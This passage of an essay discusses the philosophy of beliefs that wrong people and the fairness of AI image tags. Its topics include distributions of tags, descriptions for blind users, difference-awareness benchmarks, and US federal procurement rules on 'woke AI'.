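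Schroeder (2018), in *When Beliefs Wrong*, adds that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and *diminishes* them, by making what they contribute through their own agency seem smaller or worse than it is. If a manager suspects that a young married woman has applied for a job because of its maternity benefits, and he is right, Schroeder accepts that his belief doesn't wrong her. It may still be reckless, like shooting through one of three closet doors when somebody is hiding behind another.

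Neither paper therefore supports a complaint about beliefs that are both true and justified. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, comes closer to supporting one. She objects that if only false or ill-willed beliefs can wrong people, we can't explain what is wrong with a "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence. She argues that because the world is unjust, it may justify many morally objectionable beliefs. This is the strongest argument for such a complaint, because it explains why accuracy might not be a complete defence. For example, if discrimination has kept women out of the building trades, it has also produced the evidence for believing that they don't belong there.

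Enoch and Spectre (2022), in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that beliefs never wrong anyone in themselves. Their best argument uses a slightly different version of the alcoholic's story, in which his wife never quite believes that he has relapsed but raises her estimate of the chance from 0.1 to 0.8. He would feel much the same hurt and might want much the same apology. Basu and Schroeder can't easily explain this, because high stakes may be a reason to wait for more evidence before settling on a belief, but a probability estimate should follow the evidence one has. If his complaint is the same in both cases, an explanation that covers only one is probably mistaken.

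The alternative is that people sometimes have a moral duty not to believe what the evidence shows. Enoch and Spectre find it hard to understand how this would work from the believer's own point of view. The wife would have to think that the evidence clearly shows her husband drank, yet refuse on moral grounds to believe it.

*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, by arguing that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while changing an estimate does not. The difference is real, since a wife who thinks it 80% likely that her husband has relapsed can still ask what happened. But it doesn't remove the difficulty, because her estimate would probably hurt him too.

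Enoch and Spectre explain the hurt differently. Something connected to the belief, such as a racist attitude behind it or a failure to look for more evidence, may wrong a person even if the belief itself does not. The belief may also harm someone without wronging them. Enoch and Spectre compare this to attraction. People can care deeply about whether others find them attractive, but nobody wrongs them by not being attracted.

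Enoch and Spectre also distinguish between knowing a statistic and applying it to a person. In a version of the Franklin case, almost all the guests at a party are white and almost all the staff are not. Knowing this is not wrong, and anyone who wanted to change it would have to know it. It follows that an arbitrarily picked non-white person is unlikely to be a guest. But to conclude that a particular non-white person is unlikely to be a guest, one has to assume they are typical, and there is seldom good evidence for that. The inference already fails ordinary standards of evidence, so Enoch and Spectre see no need for a special moral rule about beliefs.

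Most of these philosophers would judge the flawless "hard hat" tagger similarly. A reader who learns from its tags how many of the men and women wear hard hats has a true and well-supported belief, and only Basu's argument suggests that such a belief might wrong someone. The reader would go wrong by assuming, because of the statistic, that a particular woman they meet can't be a builder.

Omitted tags are more troubling. In the invented archive of executives, the tagger left "executive" off the pictures of 40 men and 80 women. A reader who assumes that everyone without the tag has a lesser job will have false beliefs about all 120 people, and those beliefs make their careers seem smaller than they are. The beliefs therefore meet both of Schroeder's conditions for wronging someone, even though every tag is correct.

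The complaint about the "hairstyle" tags concerns attention, so it can hold even if the tags produce no false belief. Saint-Croix thinks the alcoholic's case is about attention too. His wife may not be able to stop the thought from occurring to her, but she can choose whether to dwell on it all evening, and any wrong she does is in dwelling on it. This account fits the complaint about salience better than the dispute over beliefs does. On this account, most readers of tags also do nothing wrong, because someone who hears "hairstyle" and briefly thinks of hair hasn't chosen to dwell on anything.

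### What the people affected can report

If experiments found no effect, critics could still point to what people say about being described in this way. Whiteley (2024), in *Attentional discrimination and victim testimony*, argues that such testimony deserves special weight when researchers are testing a hypothesis, not only when they are looking for one. The argument relies on what the philosopher Hilkje Hänel calls *moral rupture*, the discomfort of feeling wronged when the accepted interpretation is that nothing is wrong. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, people often called the behaviour flirting or office banter, but women who had experienced it could tell that these descriptions didn't fit.

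Whiteley thinks uneven attention is hidden in several ways. Nobody can see another person's attention directly, and people are poor at reporting even their own eye movements. Workplace complaints procedures usually require evidence of clear misconduct. A woman who complains that her manager remembers men's achievements slightly better than women's also risks being called oversensitive, so she may say nothing.

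The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld has criticised the use of testimony in research on microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights. Whiteley explains that he has two main worries. The first is that people who report a slight are guessing at someone else's thoughts in an ambiguous situation. "Where are you from?" may imply that someone doesn't belong, or may simply express curiosity. The second is that researchers have often chosen participants who already believed that microaggressions occur. One study recruited African American academics who had said that subtle racism still existed in the United States. Lilienfeld recommends asking independent observers and people with a wider range of opinions.

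Whiteley replies that moral rupture makes people think critically about the accepted interpretation, so those who have been through it are more like trained observers than guessers. Outsiders are more likely to miss what that interpretation hides. Whiteley would still use other methods, but would examine their results more sceptically when they don't support what victims report.

This is a good reason to expect that people who have been wronged will notice things others miss. It is less useful for deciding *who* has been wronged, because someone who misreads a harmless question may feel the same discomfort. Examining unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones is also dangerous, since it could let a mistaken hypothesis survive for a long time.

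Uneven tagging is also harder for the people tagged to notice than the treatment in Whiteley's cases. An employee sees her manager every day and can compare how he treats her with how he treats her male colleagues. A congresswoman may never see her own tags, let alone those of hundreds of men. She would probably learn of the pattern from an audit, so her testimony could not have revealed it.

She could still say what the pattern means to her once she has seen it, which is the kind of evidence Hellman's view requires. Lilienfeld's advice and Whiteley's are compatible here. Women's reactions would be strong evidence of the "hairstyle" tags' social meaning if women with very different politics all took the tags as a put-down, and weaker evidence if only women already worried about biased software did.

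Testimony might suggest that a wrong began before anyone felt it. A woman who discovers that her colleagues have secretly ranked women by their looks for years may say that they wronged her all along, not just on the day she found out. Her claim is persuasive, but her colleagues acted deliberately. If she learned instead about the deleted file of tags, she might well want the parliament to fix its software, but she would be unlikely to say that the file had injured her.

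## What distribution of tags developers should aim for

A parliament that wanted to fix the "hairstyle" tagger would have to decide how its tags should be distributed. The tags could match what the pictures show, or the developer could equalise tag rates, equalise mention rates, remove contested words or let users choose. The archive in which 30 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women wear hard hats illustrates the drawbacks of most of these options.

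| Aim | Men tagged | Women tagged | False tags | True tags withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag every visible hard hat | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal tag rates, by adding tags | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Equal tag rates, by withholding tags | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Equal mention rates of 60% | 18 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Remove "hard hat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

If the developer equalises tag rates by adding tags, only 5 of the 30 women tagged "hard hat" will be wearing one. A blind user who hears the tag in a description of a woman should expect it to be wrong five times out of six. If the developer withholds tags instead, every remaining tag is correct, but the tagger applies a double standard, tagging all of the women's hard hats and only a sixth of the men's.

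Equal mention rates need no false tags. If the tagger mentions a share *m* of each group's hard hats, the gap in tag rates is

*m* × (30 − 5) = 25*m* percentage points,

which is 15 points at a mention rate of 60%. Mirroring the pictures exactly means setting *m* to 1, and removing the tag means setting it to 0, the only value at which the gap disappears.

A developer might prefer tags that match real-world proportions. Suppose again that women make up a quarter of the people in hard hats on real building sites. Withholding the tag from 15 of the men would leave 5 women among 20 tagged pictures, which is a quarter. Adding 5 pictures of women in hard hats to the archive would give 10 women among 40, also a quarter, while keeping every correct tag. Changing the collection is the better remedy here, but only someone who controls the pictures can do it; Facebook, for example, can't add photographs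 to its users' albums.

### How often to mention a thing

A developer who aims for equal mention rates still has to decide how high the rate should be. The parliament could lower the women's rate for "hairstyle" to the men's, or raise the men's to the women's. The lower rate makes more sense for official portraits, because a tagger that returns about five words per picture, as Google's did for Schwemmer and colleagues, would have to drop other tags to mention hairstyles more often. A hairdresser's catalogue would need the higher rate.

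Developers also have to compare the mention rates of different tags. Suppose lipstick is visible on 80 of 100 women and on no men, and a lectern is visible in 50 pictures of each group. A tagger that mentions 90% of the lipstick and 10% of the lecterns will attach "lipstick" to 72 women and "lectern" to 5 people of each sex. These tags meet the condition of equal mention rates, yet they still present the women mainly through their looks. If the two percentages were swapped, "lipstick" would appear on 8 women and "lectern" on 45 people of each sex.

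Equal mention rates are the best target for plain tags, provided that developers first decide which features matter for the pictures' purpose and apply that decision to everyone. Developers would do better to leave out words like "beautiful" or "intelligent" than to equalize their rates, because nobody can tell from a picture whether those words are true.

### When equal tags erase a group

Equal tag rates can cause harm even when they remove a stereotype. Katzman and colleagues consider making the tags for Black football players resemble those for white players. They warn that forcing the two distributions to match can deny the role group membership plays in people's lives, which they consider a form of erasure.

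They don't say which tags they mean, but an invented case shows how it could happen. Suppose 10 of 100 pictures of Black players show them kneeling in protest against racism, compared with 1 of 100 pictures of white players. A tagger that had equal tag rates and added no false tags could tag at most one picture in each group with "protest", so it would miss at least nine of the Black players' ten protests. A tagger with equal mention rates could tag all eleven.

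Another of their examples, a picture of women marching for the vote, is also a problem for equal mention rates. A tagger describes it as "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are true, and a tagger that never uses "women" treats every picture alike. But the tags omit that the marchers were women, which is central to why they marched. A developer may want "women" to appear here but not in every office portrait. No single mention rate can achieve that, because the word's relevance depends on the picture.

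Katzman and colleagues also see good reasons for leaving groups unnamed. Removing group names from the tags avoids treating the boundaries between groups as fixed, and it can make people less visible to those who would attack or monitor them. But naming a group can win recognition for injustices it has suffered, and naming men, who often go unmarked, can draw attention to their privilege. They suggest that the choice should depend partly on how the tagger is used. A social media platform might remove risky words, while a service for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than attaching some false tags. That advice gives no clear answer for Facebook, which is both a social media platform and a service for blind users.

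### Fairness that requires a distinction

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more generally that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. In one example, a clothing shop forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. American law lets the shop refuse a baseball cap but requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. A tagger that called both "hat" would leave out the hijab's religious significance, which is the reason for the legal difference.

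They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions for language models. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first kind that a model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* is

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions),

where an unwarranted distinction is one that the model draws between groups it should have treated alike. A model that always found a difference, and found the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness and 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that treated everyone alike would score 0 for difference awareness.

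Two of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored almost perfectly on popular tests of fairness but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after such an instruction. A developer who simply tells a vision-language model to tag people "without bias" could therefore lose correct tags.

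Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, they tested ten models, including some from 2026, and suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They asked each model to first decide whether the situation called for distinguishing the groups, then answer. This procedure gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But correcting a model's first decision sometimes made its final answer worse.

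A tagger could follow the same two steps, first asking whether a person's group matters to what the picture shows and then choosing the words. This might help in the suffragists' case, although neither team tested tags, and it would still require judgement. Half of Wang, Phan and colleagues' question sets are *descriptive*, meaning the answers depend on facts, and the other half are *normative*, meaning they depend on values. One normative set asks whether anyone should make a special effort to raise the share of Black Americans in an occupation, and the researchers accept that people may reject the values behind its answers. Taggers also make normative choices, such as whether to mention a hard hat that is visible in the picture.

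A gap in tag rates is hard to interpret unless the auditor first says what the tags are for. Many tests have the same weakness because they only measure how often a model associates a word with a group, without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang, Phan and colleagues left such tests out of their collection for this reason.

### Making women easier to find

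A developer might try to help women by tagging their pictures "woman" or "female executive" so that people looking for them can find them. Whiteley describes a drawback of such efforts in *Making Womanness Striking*, a post on the Blog of the APA about projects that promote women in philosophy.

Whiteley distinguishes two kinds of salience. Men are *accessible* in philosophy because they come to mind first when someone thinks of a philosopher. A woman philosopher's gender is *striking* because it stands out, like a red postbox on a grey street. Groups and books for women philosophers are meant to make women more accessible, but putting gender in their names may also make it more striking. That would repeat the habit they are meant to counter, of seeing these philosophers as women first.

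The evidence for this is indirect. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no conscious experience. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma found that philosophers who read about "zombies" were more inclined to attribute rotting bodies to them than philosophers who read about "duplicates". Whiteley infers that a dominant way of seeing women may also survive in a setting that explicitly rejects it. On this view, Buxton and Whiting's book ended up under women and gender studies partly because it drew attention to its subjects' gender. That may be right, but a bookseller could also have put it there because it was about women. Whiteley values these projects and is unsure what they should do differently.

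Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by making women easier to find without drawing more attention to their gender. In the invented archive with equal numbers of male and female executives, the tagger attached "executive" to 60 men and 20 women. If the developer raised the women's mention rate to the men's, a search for "executive" would return 60 men and 60 women, and no picture would need a gender tag.

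A tagger that does name groups could also adapt Whiteley's suggestion of making *men's* gender more striking. It could use "man" as readily as "woman", and "white" as readily as "Black". Readers would then have less reason to treat men or white people as the norm.

### Google's removal of "man" and "woman"

In 2020, Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision and began returning "person" instead. According to VentureBeat, Google said that appearance can't reveal gender and also cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

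Research on similar services gave some support to Google's decision. Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues had found that services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others correctly identified the gender of more than 95% of men and women who were not transgender, but misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. The services got the gender wrong for everyone who had no gender identity, which was inevitable if the only answers were "man" and "woman". Scheuerman welcomed Google's decision, but thought the company was also trying to set itself apart from its competitors.

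The decision also meant that customers could no longer use these labels to find pictures of women, or to count how many of an archive's pictures showed women. Such counts are useful to anyone who wants to correct an imbalance. Customers may have lost little in practice, though, because Google's tagger had already missed nearly all the women in the grey T-shirt portraits.

Removing two words also did not even out tags for hair or clothes, which don't name a group. Using a different confidence threshold for women's pictures to even those out would require the tagger to guess which pictures showed women, which Google had just said it could not do. A developer who agrees with Google can still retrain the whole tagger and then check its mention rates on portraits of people who have reported their own gender.

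### Describing people to blind users

When a word is missing, blind users may not learn something every sighted person sees. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares how Facebook and two American museums handled this. The paper's evidence about Facebook comes from what the company published or told journalists, not from tests of its software.

To build its original vocabulary, Facebook asked 30 people to pick out three to ten prominent things in each of many photographs, and took the 200 most common answers. It then removed 103 of them, some because they were hard to define, such as "young" and "happy", and others because they concerned identity. The company left out gender because it considered it too personal and too dependent on culture to infer from a photograph. For other words, it required a confidence level of about 80%, and up to 98%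 for a few sensitive ones. A Facebook representative suggested that the software might name a person's race if its confidence level was high enough.

This caution made the descriptions very thin. The artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through the system, and it described President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Chancey Fleet, an accessibility expert, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community".

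The museums started from nearly the opposite principle. The Cooper Hewitt museum in New York says describers should generally share whatever they can see with people who can't. Its guidelines recommend describing skin tone, age and visible disabilities, and naming gender when a person clearly performs it or the describer can verify it. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago is stricter and requires gender to be both evident and verifiable. Museums can take this much care because they have far fewer images to describe. The Chicago museum had about 2,500 works, while Facebook's users uploaded 350 million pictures a day.

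Many blind users seem to want a compromise. Hanley and colleagues cite interviews from 2021 by Cynthia Bennett and her colleagues with 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Of these, 24 thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity. A description could mention someone's skin tone, hairstyle and clothes and let the listener draw conclusions, as a sighted person would. The sample is small, but it consists of people whom a wrong guess is especially likely to affect.

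The compromise conflicts with the complaint about "hairstyle", because a system that avoids "woman" by mentioning long hair and jewellery will attach more words about looks to women, which is the pattern that Katzman and colleagues object to. The system can avoid a double standard by describing everyone's hair and clothes equally often, but listeners may read too much into the few details in a short description. Hanley and colleagues give the example of "person" and "red nail polish", which might lead a listener to conclude that the person is a woman and strengthen the link between nail polish and women.

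Developers who tag only what is visible still have to choose what to mention. For example, software can recognise a wheelchair reliably, and few people would dispute the word, but mentioning it may be essential in one photograph and draw needless attention to someone's disability in another. Hanley and colleagues conclude that confidence in a tag's accuracy is never enough to justify attaching it.

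Image descriptions have become less cautious as generative models have taken over writing them. The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2025 readily named the race of Black and Asian people but rarely named the race of white people. Nearly all of Cooper Hewitt's examples mention skin tone. A developer who wanted to follow the museum would describe skin tone either for everyone, including white people, or for no one.

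### Leaving the choice to users

Users can settle some of these questions for themselves. Cooper Hewitt offers a short description of each picture and a longer one for visitors who want more. In 2021, Facebook began letting users expand its descriptions, because screen-reader users wanted more detail about pictures from friends and family than about others. Wang, Phan and colleagues mention a similar approach in translation. When a Turkish sentence doesn't reveal a doctor's gender, the software can show both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" in English.

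Letting users choose works well when the main question is how much a blind listener wants to know. It also answers the charge of paternalism, since no company has to decide that blind people are better off not hearing about gender or race. But someone still has to choose the default description, and many users will never change it. Users also can't ask for a word that the system doesn't have.

Letting users choose their tags helps less if the tags harm the people in the pictures. Someone who asked to hear about women's looks and men's jobs would get the pattern that Katzman and colleagues consider harmful, and the women pictured would have no say. Developers could let users set the level of detail, such as "include hair and clothing", without offering separate settings for women and men.

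### Gemini and the order on "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after it had produced, among other things, pictures of racially diverse Nazis. This resembles equalising the hard-hat tags by adding 25 false ones, although Gemini was inventing people rather than tagging existing pictures. Wang, Phan and colleagues trace the failure to treating every difference between groups as unfair. It is reasonable to show a range of races when a user asks for doctors, but not when they ask for Nazis.

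The episode became part of the case for an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which fits Gemini, though the order doesn't name it. Federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and put accuracy first. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

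This is an official preference for accuracy over adjusted representation, but only in government purchasing. It probably covers a vision-language model that writes tags in answer to a prompt, but not an older tagger that only scores a fixed list of words. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. OMB told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. For tools that generate images, agencies need to apply the guidance only "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

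Some critics find these rules too weak, and others find them too vague. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides for little scrutiny of existing contracts. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, asks what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major problems with a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government.

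GSA then removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles". The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist who considers the original requirement unworkable and was delighted by the cuts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries that "ideological" could mean whatever officials dislike.

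The Pentagon followed the order more closely. On October 20, it sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Officials may adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks.

These rules don't settle which true tags a model should attach. Adding 25 false "hard hat" tags would clearly conflict with truth-seeking, but an official could also call withholding 25 true ones a suppression of facts, which the order lists under DEI. The "hairstyle" tags are a harder case. They are all true, so a vendor could defend leaving them unchanged. But the order also lists discrimination on the basis of sex under DEI, and mentioning women's hair far more often than men's looks like a mild form of it. A vendor could remove this double standard by evening out the mention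 rates without adding any false tags, yet an official could still call the change a manipulation of representation.
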